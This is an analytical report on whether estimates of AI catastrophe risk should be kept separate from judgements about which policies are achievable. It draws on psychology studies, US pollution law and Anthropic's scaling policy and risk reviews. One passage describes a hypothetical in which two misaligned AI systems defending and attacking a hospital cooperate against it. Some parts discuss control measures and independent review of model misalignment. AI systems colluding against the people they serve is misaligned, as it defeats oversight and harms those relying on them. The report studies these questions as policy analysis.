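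Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this. Their 2025 essay makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and they support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A law that requires companies to report incidents is useful whether the risk is tiny or enormous. A danger that becomes measurable only when it is too late to prevent is a harder case. Better reporting might not reveal it in time, so a government would have to decide on restrictions without the evidence it wanted.

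The AI Futures Project concentrates on the 2025 essay's category of "speculative" risks, which might turn out to be zero once people know more. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, whose probability they think further observation is unlikely to settle. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The AI Futures Project reads them as suggesting that policymakers should give it low priority, but acknowledges that they don't explicitly say so.

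The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction makes sense. Forecasters on Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war too, with a quarter putting the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and a quarter at 40% or more. New information, such as whether China planned to invade Taiwan, could also change those forecasts dramatically. The group argues that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the distinction did make sense. It compares this to early 2020, when some people dismissed Covid because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and so acted as though they were certain of being safe despite their uncertainty.

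That is a fair criticism of people who ignore speculative risks, but less so of people who want to investigate them. When the risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative, astronomers took more measurements, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI for much the same reason. But astronomers had seven years before YR4 could hit, and nobody knows whether the AI research will finish before the danger arrives.

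The AI Futures Project also points out that resilience may not work against misaligned AI. If a hospital uses AI to defend itself against hackers' AI, and both systems are misaligned, they might cooperate against the hospital. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer the group point by point, saying the two sides would talk past each other. Their general answer is that people can limit an AI system's power from outside, in ways the system can't escape by improving itself. Whether resilience would be enough therefore depends partly on whether such limits would hold, and so on how dangerous misaligned AI would be.

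The two sides agree on many policies. Both support transparency requirements, and according to the AI Futures Project they also agree on whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. It calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor think agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs.

### One measure that pays at any estimate, and two that don't

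Some invented numbers show how far this agreement can go. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000. A government is considering three measures:

- A security programme for hospitals and power grids costs 2. It prevents ordinary cyberattacks that would have cost 3, and it also makes a catastrophe one-twentieth less likely.
- A stockpile of emergency supplies costs 10. It is useless in normal times but would reduce the damage from a catastrophe by a fifth.
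- A ban on more capable AI costs 50 and halves the chance of a catastrophe.

| Measure | Net benefit if the risk is 1% | Net benefit if the risk is 20% | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security programme | +1.5 | +11 | 0% |
| Stockpile | −8 | +30 | 5% |
| Ban | −45 | +50 | 10% |

The security programme is worthwhile even if AI poses no catastrophic risk, because the ordinary damage it prevents outweighs its cost. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can therefore both vote for it without settling their disagreement, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

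They can't avoid the disagreement over the other two. The stockpile is a resilience measure and restricts nobody, but whether it is worth the money depends on the risk. It is a bargain if the risk is 20%, but a waste if it is 1%. A government that wants to build resilience still has to decide how much to spend, and that depends partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who accepts the costs and effects in the example but opposes the ban is acting as though the risk were below 10%, even if they refuse to give a number.

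Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute the claim that a ban would halve the risk. If people evaded the ban so easily that it reduced the risk by only a twentieth, it would do more harm than good at any risk below 100%, and nobody would need an estimate to reject it. Some people would also reject a ban on principle, as an unjustified limit on freedom, though fewer might do so if they thought the risk was 20%. Everyone else couldn't rule out a ban just because nobody can estimate the risk. They would also need to know that governments couldn't enforce it.

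## Evidence that disliked or missing remedies change beliefs about danger

Someone who thinks governments could never enforce a ban on advanced AI may come to believe, without noticing, that AI is less dangerous. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way about climate change, crime, Covid-19 and a few other problems. Most of their experiments concern remedies that people dislike, and the evidence about problems with no apparent remedy is weaker.

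### Four studies of solution aversion

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) wanted to explain why US Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that many Republicans were reacting less to the problem than to its best-known remedies, such as carbon taxes and regulation, which conflict with a belief in free markets.

The first of their four studies was correlational, so it could not show whether disliking the remedies causes the doubt or the doubt causes the dislike. Much larger surveys have the same problem. In a national sample, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support climate policies. They acknowledged that opposition to the policies might be weakening belief in climate change.

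Study 2 avoids this problem because it was an experiment. Its 121 participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated either a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market one, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

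This result rests on only 40 Republicans. The percentages match 4 out of 18 people in one group and 12 out of 22 in the other. If three of those 12 had answered differently, the gap would have shrunk from 32 percentage points to 19. A standard calculation gives a range of about 4 to 61 points for the true gap. The experiment is some evidence that the remedy mattered, but it gives little information about the size of the effect.

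Some accounts of the study give 17% and 64% instead. Those figures come from a different measure of belief in the same experiment. They match 3 out of 18 and 14 out of 22, so they appear to describe the same 40 Republicans. Quoting only this larger gap makes the effect look stronger than the study as a whole supports.

Study 2 also compared two remedies without a control group, so reading about regulation may have made Republicans more sceptical, or reading about the free market may have made them less so.

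Study 3 was about air pollution that harms the lungs, and Campbell and Kay again attributed part of Republicans' scepticism to a clash between their values and the usual remedies. In Study 4, participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins are when the remedy was looser laws. This counts against the idea that only conservatives adjust the facts to suit their politics. The same reaction to disliked remedies might also explain why Democrats' answers didn't change in Study 2, since neither climate remedy threatened their values much.

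None of the three experiments had more than 188 participants, and the researchers themselves said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

### Covid-19, geoengineering and neutral issues

*Not My Pandemic* (Chu, Yang and Liu, 2021) tested the same idea on Covid-19. The study analysed answers collected in September 2020 from 438 Americans, roughly half of them Republicans. Each participant watched a one-minute video that emphasised either strict government policies or market competition as the way to control the pandemic. Both videos ended with the same expert estimates of American deaths by the end of the year, which were 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

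These estimates are conditional, and both groups saw the same expert figures, so the choice of video should have made little difference. It made no significant difference for liberals. Conservatives gave lower estimates after the video about regulation, but only for the case where people followed the guidelines. When the researchers instead sorted participants by support for free markets, strong supporters also gave lower estimates after that video, but only for the case where people ignored the guidelines. So two of the four comparisons came out as predicted. Chu and his coauthors call this a successful replication, but "partly successful" would be more accurate, because the theory doesn't explain why each effect appeared in only one case.

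*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Dan Kahan of Yale and his colleagues, describes an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and England. Before everyone evaluated the same evidence that human activity is heating the planet, some participants read about limits on carbon emissions and others read about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming. Unlike Campbell and Kay's Study 2, the experiment also included a group that read about no remedy. According to the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015), people who read about geoengineering disagreed less along cultural lines about whether the evidence was valid, while people who read about emission limits disagreed more than those who read about neither.

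If that is right, a remedy can either widen or narrow a dispute about facts. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, denies that the experiment showed any narrowing. Polarization can also fall without beliefs becoming more accurate, because two groups move closer together whether sceptics become more convinced or believers become less so. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, reports finding no support for some people's fear that hearing about a technical fix would make the public complacent.

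Climate change and Covid-19 were already political, so participants may have been repeating what they had heard from their own side. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, avoided this problem by choosing issues on which liberals and conservatives did not already disagree. In four experiments, the two sides began to disagree about how much an issue mattered once the researchers paired it with a liberal or a conservative remedy. Participants played down a problem when they disliked the remedy and exaggerated it when they liked the remedy. Kafka and her coauthors call the second effect "solution attraction". The charge that people exaggerate AI risk because they already want strict control of AI companies describes something similar. The effect in the experiments depended partly on whether participants believed that one party's gains must be the other party's losses.

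The new experiments measured how concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved, which is not quite the same as estimating its risk. People can reasonably give a problem lower priority when its only remedy is bad. To show that the remedy changed people's beliefs about danger, researchers would need to ask them how likely the harm was and how bad it would be.

### When no remedy is in sight

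A disliked remedy and a missing one may give people different reasons to play down a danger. An AI researcher who wants a treaty but thinks governments will never sign it has no reason to deny the danger in order to avoid the treaty. She might still play down the danger because it is painful to believe in a catastrophe that nobody can prevent.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that dire warnings about the climate threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warnings.

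Researchers first measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed in a just world, by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". The students then read a news article about global warming. Both versions began with the same facts, but one ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. The half who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. The half who read about solutions became less sceptical.

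In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half the volunteers were given sentences about justice prevailing. They all then watched a video of children in danger, meant to illustrate the threat to future generations. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice came away more sceptical about global warming. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* quotes the researchers' conclusion that fear-based appeals can backfire, "especially when not coupled with a clear solution".

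The experiments give only weak support to the claim about remedies. In the first, the two articles differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a remedy, so either difference could explain the result. The second did not vary the remedy. A cleaner test would use equally frightening articles, half with a remedy and half without. Neither experiment described a remedy that would work but that governments would never adopt, which is the case that matters most for AI.

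The samples were also very small. Feinberg and Willer later joined two colleagues in planning several replications with 6,860 people in total, because the original studies had too few participants and public opinion had changed (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). The plan provides no new results, but it shows that the original researchers did not think 142 people were enough to settle the question. The result also may not hold everywhere. Researchers who tested a range of climate messages in many countries write on Resilience that responses varied from person to person and from country to country.

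In *Perceptions of powerlessness are negatively associated with taking action on climate change*, Williams and Jaftha surveyed 352 Australians, repeating an earlier survey of New Zealanders. They asked how much people's decisions had been influenced by feelings of powerlessness, such as the feeling that climate change is too big for one person's actions to affect. People who reported more influence were less likely to have changed their behaviour because of climate change. Among the 285 who had changed it, those who reported more influence tended to rate climate change as a less important reason for the change (correlation −0.21).

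That measure of importance concerns people's motives, and someone can think a danger is enormous without changing how they travel or eat. A more direct measure of belief combined questions about how severe climate change is, how soon people should deal with it and how much humans contribute to it. Its correlation with powerlessness was −0.23, so differences in powerlessness account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The survey also can't show which came first. Feeling powerless may make people doubt the danger, or people who doubt the danger may readily agree that their own actions don't matter. 70% of the participants called climate change a "huge" problem, so many of them must have felt at least somewhat powerless without denying the danger.

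### Distrust of the person who proposes the remedy

A person who becomes less convinced of a danger after hearing a remedy isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees, and a scientist then says they will. If the reader thinks an honest scientist would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader should now be 80% confident.

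If the scientist goes on to demand a carbon tax, the reader may suspect that the warning was only a way to get one. Say the reader gives even odds that the scientist is honest or would have issued the warning regardless of the evidence. The chance of hearing the warning is then 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false, and the reader's confidence should be:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

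The remedy has lowered the reader's confidence from 80% to 60% without wishful thinking. But even complete distrust would only take the reader back to 50%. So if people who read a warning with a disliked remedy became less worried than people who read no warning, this kind of distrust couldn't explain it.

Distrust could explain part of the Covid-19 result, because the same video presented both the remedy and the death estimates. Direct evidence on distrust is mixed. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) found that Americans thought a scientist less credible for proposing compulsory flu shots but not for proposing controversial climate laws. But the climate result was an average, so a loss of trust among conservatives could have cancelled out a gain among liberals.

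Readers may also infer from a remedy which party a message comes from. Van Boven and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans tend to support policies from their own party. They also found that most Republicans in national surveys in 2014 and 2016 believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. Solution aversion therefore can't fully explain why the parties fight over climate policy.

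People may also demand more evidence without believing any less in the danger. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares solution aversion to a patient's reaction to a diagnosis. A patient facing a year of gruelling treatment might insist on a second opinion, while one who only needs a pill might just take it. By Rudner's reasoning, the first patient is sensible, and would be wrong only to think that the treatment's harshness made the illness less likely. Asking people for a number, as in the temperature and Covid-19 experiments, makes it easier to tell whether they believe less or just want more evidence than asking whether they "accept" the science.

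### How to test this on AI risk

An experiment on AI could separate these explanations if every participant gave a conditional estimate, such as the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years if governments adopt no new rules. Researchers would first ask which policies each person likes. A few weeks later, they would give nearly everyone the same warning about AI and randomly vary what came with it. One group would get the warning alone, and another would get no warning, as a baseline.

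The table shows the change each explanation predicts in the conditional estimate. The first two rows each compare a group with people who read only the warning. The last row compares a hopeless remedy with the same remedy described as one that governments could adopt.

| What comes with the warning | Dislike of the remedy | Distrust of the author | Discomfort at having no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
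| A disliked remedy from the warning's author | Falls | Falls | No change |
| The same disliked remedy from somebody else | Falls | No change | No change |
| A welcome remedy that governments will never adopt | No change | No change | Falls |

The text would have to explain that the remedy is hopeless for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a voting rule that lets one country block a treaty, because a refusal by well-informed officials could itself be evidence of safety.

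Participants should also give an overall forecast. In the last row, someone who reasons well would raise the forecast but leave the conditional estimate unchanged. If both numbers fell, that would be good evidence of the error that proponents of the separation view warn against. The researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share who call a catastrophe likely. Campbell and Kay's temperature result came from about 20 Republicans in each group.

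### From the public to the experts

Even a clear result from such an experiment would be about the public, not about AI researchers or professional forecasters. Participants in the existing studies were mostly students, volunteers and members of online survey panels, and they typically saw one short text or video before answering. A specialist who has thought about AI risk for ten years probably wouldn't change an estimate because of one paragraph about a treaty. But specialists' estimates depend heavily on personal judgement, which may give their policy preferences more influence. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

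Researchers could test whether unpopular remedies change experts' beliefs about danger by randomly varying which remedy a survey describes. Saeri and colleagues, for example, could have told a random half of their 272 specialists about a popular remedy and the other half about an unpopular one before asking them to estimate risk under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 46 biosecurity experts would have been too small for this.

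An average effect also can't show why a particular person doubts a danger. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, 78% of the Republicans who read about regulation expected less warming than the figure in the statement, compared with 45% of those who read about the free market. If the market remedy had no effect of its own, about 45 of every 78 doubters in the regulation group would have doubted the figure anyway, so it would be wrong to attribute their doubt to solution aversion.

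## Separating danger from achievable policy in practice: air and water law, and AI safety documents

Specialists can unknowingly adjust their estimates of a danger to fit the policies that seem achievable. Institutions can guard against this with rules about who judges what, and when. American air and water law has separated judgements of harm from judgements of cost since the 1970s, long enough to show where such rules work and where they fail. AI companies began trying something similar in 2023.

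### Clean air: a limit set without regard to cost

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants such as ozone and soot. Each limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA tightened the limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, the American Trucking Associations sued, arguing that the agency should have considered the cost. Part of their argument was that very strict limits might close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty would also make people ill.

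In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had explicitly told the agency to weigh costs in other parts of the Act, so it was unlikely to have granted such an important power implicitly in a phrase about public health.

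States consider cost afterwards, when they decide how to meet the limit. A state can choose the cheapest cuts, for example from power stations instead of small workshops, and Congress gave the smoggiest areas up to twenty years to comply. The Los Angeles area has still not met the 1997 ozone limit, but that failure has not changed the EPA's view of how ozone affects the lungs.

The law stops the EPA from using cost to justify the limit it sets, but a president can still cite cost as a reason to delay a new one. In 2008 the EPA set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although its scientific advisers had recommended 60 to 70. Lisa Jackson, who took over the agency the next year, prepared a stricter limit. In 2011 President Obama asked her to withdraw it, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The EPA did not adopt a limit of 70 until 2015.

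### Drinking water: a goal of zero and a limit of 4

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires two numbers for most contaminants. One is a health goal, set without regard to cost at a level where the EPA expects no harm to anyone, with a margin of safety. The other is an enforceable limit, which must be as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account.

PFOA is a chemical that manufacturers used for decades to make non-stick coatings. In April 2024 the EPA set the goal for PFOA at zero, because it considers the chemical likely to cause cancer and has found no dose it can call safe. It set the limit at 4 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can reliably measure. The agency estimated that the whole rule, which also covered several related chemicals, would cost about $1.5 billion a year, and that the benefits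 it could express in dollars would be worth about the same.

The limit and the goal can change for different reasons. If laboratories learned to measure 1 part per trillion, the limit might fall without any new discovery about PFOA's effects on the body. Research showing that doses below 2 parts per trillion were harmless could raise the goal, even if water treatment had not improved.

The EPA's 2024 rule gave water systems until 2029 to meet its limit on PFOA. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limit but planned to extend the deadline to 2031. Under either deadline, no system had to comply in 2026. In announcing this plan, the agency did not claim that PFOA was safer than it had thought.

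Since 1996 the EPA has also had the power to set a weaker limit than the feasible one when the benefits of the feasible limit would not justify its cost. It used this power for arsenic in 2001, setting the limit at 10 parts per billion although the goal was zero and it judged 3 feasible. Readers can see from these numbers that most of the gap between the goal and the limit came from a judgement about whether further protection was worth the money.

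### Where no level is harmless

The *Whitman* rule is easiest to follow when a pollutant has a safe level. Suppose instead that fine particles kill 100 people a year (an invented figure) for every microgram per cubic metre of air, however clean the air already is. A limit of 12 micrograms then leaves 1,200 deaths a year, a limit of 9 leaves 900, and only a limit of zero leaves none. The health evidence gives no reason to stop at 12 or 9. Reaching zero would mean shutting down most of modern industry, so an official who chooses 9 must have some view of how much disruption is worth accepting, even if she never consults an economic analysis.

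Justice Stephen Breyer tried to resolve this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Whitman*. He agreed that the EPA could not consider cost, but said the Act did not require a world without risk, which would mean returning to a pre-industrial society. The agency could consider how serious a harm was, how many people it affected and which risks the public ordinarily tolerates. These criteria are sensible, but the risks people tolerate depend partly on the cost of avoiding them. People accept the danger of driving, for example, because they need to get to work.

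In her 1995 article "The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation", the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that agencies exaggerate how much science contributed to the limits they set so that they don't have to answer for the policy choices behind them. Courts tend to defer to an agency's technical findings, and an official who says the evidence required a particular limit doesn't have to defend a value judgement. Citizens who object then have to argue about toxicology, even though their disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable.

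The 1997 ozone decision shows how hard it is to tell whether she is right in a given case. The EPA's scientific advisers said the evidence showed no clear dividing line between the limits under consideration, which ran from 70 to 90 parts per billion. The agency chose 80 and defended it entirely on health grounds, as the law required, so nobody there could have admitted it if cost had influenced the choice.

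Even PFOA's goal of zero is partly a policy choice. The EPA sets the goal at zero for chemicals likely to cause cancer unless evidence shows a safe dose. The 1983 National Research Council committee wanted agencies to adopt standing assumptions of this sort, and this one is reasonable, but no experiment could establish that one molecule does harm. Wagner wanted agencies to say openly where the science ended and policy began. Water law makes that easier because officials can account for cost when they set the limit. Under air law, they have only one number to set and a strong incentive to describe every reason for it as a health reason.

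### Anthropic's if-then commitments

No comparable American statute sets safety standards for AI models, so some companies have written their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised that if a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, it would have stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

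The commitment had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional on what other companies did, but many readers took it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

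Some of the promises worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers about biology. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

Other parts disappointed Anthropic. It had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available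 by the time such trials finish.

A company acting alone might also have been unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. RAND called its highest level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How an unreachable requirement puts pressure on a finding

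According to Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Crossing them would require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do the public little good, because rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

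Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have hurt the company badly, and Karnofsky thought the benefit would have been small. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

Karnofsky is defending a change he spent a year promoting, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But his admission also embarrasses his employer, and pressure could easily matter in the setting he describes. Anthropic (2026) records that on 10 February 2026 the company decided Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. If the evidence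 supports any figure from 40% to 70% for the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, someone who dreads the consequences can choose 45% without saying anything false.

This is close to the error that the separation view warns against, except that the company had imposed the remedy on itself. Air law has the same weakness. A stricter ozone limit obliges states to act, and in 2011 the expected burden delayed the limit. PFOA's goal of zero doesn't directly oblige anyone to act, so officials can state it more freely. But a judgement that obliges nobody to act is also easy to ignore, which is why water law ties the enforceable limit to the goal.

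### What version 3.0 separated

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced most of the conditional promises with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low.

| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to show |
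|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain at least its existing safeguards | Small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Apply those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Even well-funded teams are unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model |
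| Double the pace of AI progress | Explore unusual security measures, record all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour | The models won't help a leading state's hackers or the company's own staff cause a catastrophe, and are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column alone because, if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. On the separation view, that was the right decision, because weakening the definition of "safe" to match what one company can achieve alone would have hidden the gap between the two columns.

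Anthropic's arrangement resembles water law in that it pairs an ambitious goal with a more modest commitment. But the EPA must by law set its limit as close to the goal as is feasible, and anyone the limit harms can challenge it in court. Anthropic decides for itself what is feasible, and nobody can sue it for setting its commitment too low.

Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival near the frontier can make such an argument, it will match their safety. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions are met. Since companies keep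 their most advanced models secret, the first two commitments may seldom apply.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, so the company assesses the danger in a separate document. Karnofsky expected these reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because an alarming conclusion would no longer automatically stop the company's work.

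Anthropic has to describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and say so if that risk is significant. It may also describe the marginal risk, which is how much its models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if every company continues, 4.9% if only Anthropic stops, and 1% if they all stop. Anthropic's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, but a collective halt would reduce the risk by 4 points. If a pause by Anthropic left AI development to careless rivals and raised the risk to 5.2%, its marginal risk would be negative.

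A marginal estimate assumes that other companies won't stop, so it includes a judgement about political feasibility. That is legitimate for a company deciding what to do alone, but a government with power over every company needs an estimate of absolute risk. Anthropic's policy partly guards against confusing the two. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies continuing by pointing to marginal risk, it has to explain what it did to encourage regulation, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

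Anthropic's policy separates risk estimates from policy decisions more than it separates the people responsible for them. The chief executive and one other officer decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to release the model, and the report must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. Managers therefore have the final say over the assessment, whereas the 2009 National Research Council committee wanted these responsibilities kept separate.

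### What the outside reviewers found

Independent reviewers are the main protection against assessments that suit the company. Anthropic's first risk report concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published that review together with an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make.

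The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), has a clearer structure. It bases its case that the models are not dangerously misaligned on eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations, so a critic can dispute a single step. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

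The most revealing dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains how to measure this. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). The company must also think it plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computers, caused much of the increase.

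Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. With the ninefold baseline, that factor gives growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two.

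No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to settle such a narrow difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's later estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the evidence showed that the threshold had been crossed, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed in July. The consequences of saying yes can influence specialists most when either answer is reasonable.

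On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that the model itself probably had not met it. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

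This gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction, because Anthropic made the announcement under the new policy before the evidence was conclusive, whereas a similar announcement under the old policy could have forced it to stop. But the support is limited, because AI had advanced a great deal since February, Anthropic had reworded the threshold, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

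### Whether the split excused a retreat

Critics think Anthropic gave up its promise because it was about to become hard to keep. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who lists the new policy among the company's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't show that the risk is acceptable. The timing gives the charge some support, since the rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out one of its thresholds. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which makes a last-minute panic less likely, but Anthropic could have foreseen the difficulty a year ahead.

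Williams and Freund also began with a negative view. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. A pause would have shown the world that a leading company thought the danger was serious. They doubt that admitting a high risk in a report while justifying a release would have the same effect.

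They came to support the change after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was better than keeping a commitment it wouldn't follow. They add that the company kept its existing safeguards, and that they had never thought it likely to pause.

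The separation view supports part of this defence. Splitting the company's list from the industry-wide one doesn't imply that AI is less dangerous because one company can't contain it, and the industry-wide list still describes what Anthropic thinks safety requires. But the split doesn't show that the company's own list includes everything it could do. Williams and Freund suggest modest additions, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Rivals would gain very little from either, so competition is a weak reason for leaving them out.

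Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways round its biological safeguards. That fits Karnofsky's belief that people work harder towards targets they can reach, though a company that sets its own targets can also choose easy ones.

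The policy has also changed several times. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 gave the independent trust the power to request outside reviews, and in version 3.4 the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, although no incident or formal threshold had forced it to.

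Six weeks is a significant delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' charge but also weakens the company's claim that acting alone is futile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws that would limit how fast companies can advance. Such laws would address another complaint from Williams and Freund, who argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for collective rules.

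### A report without recommendations

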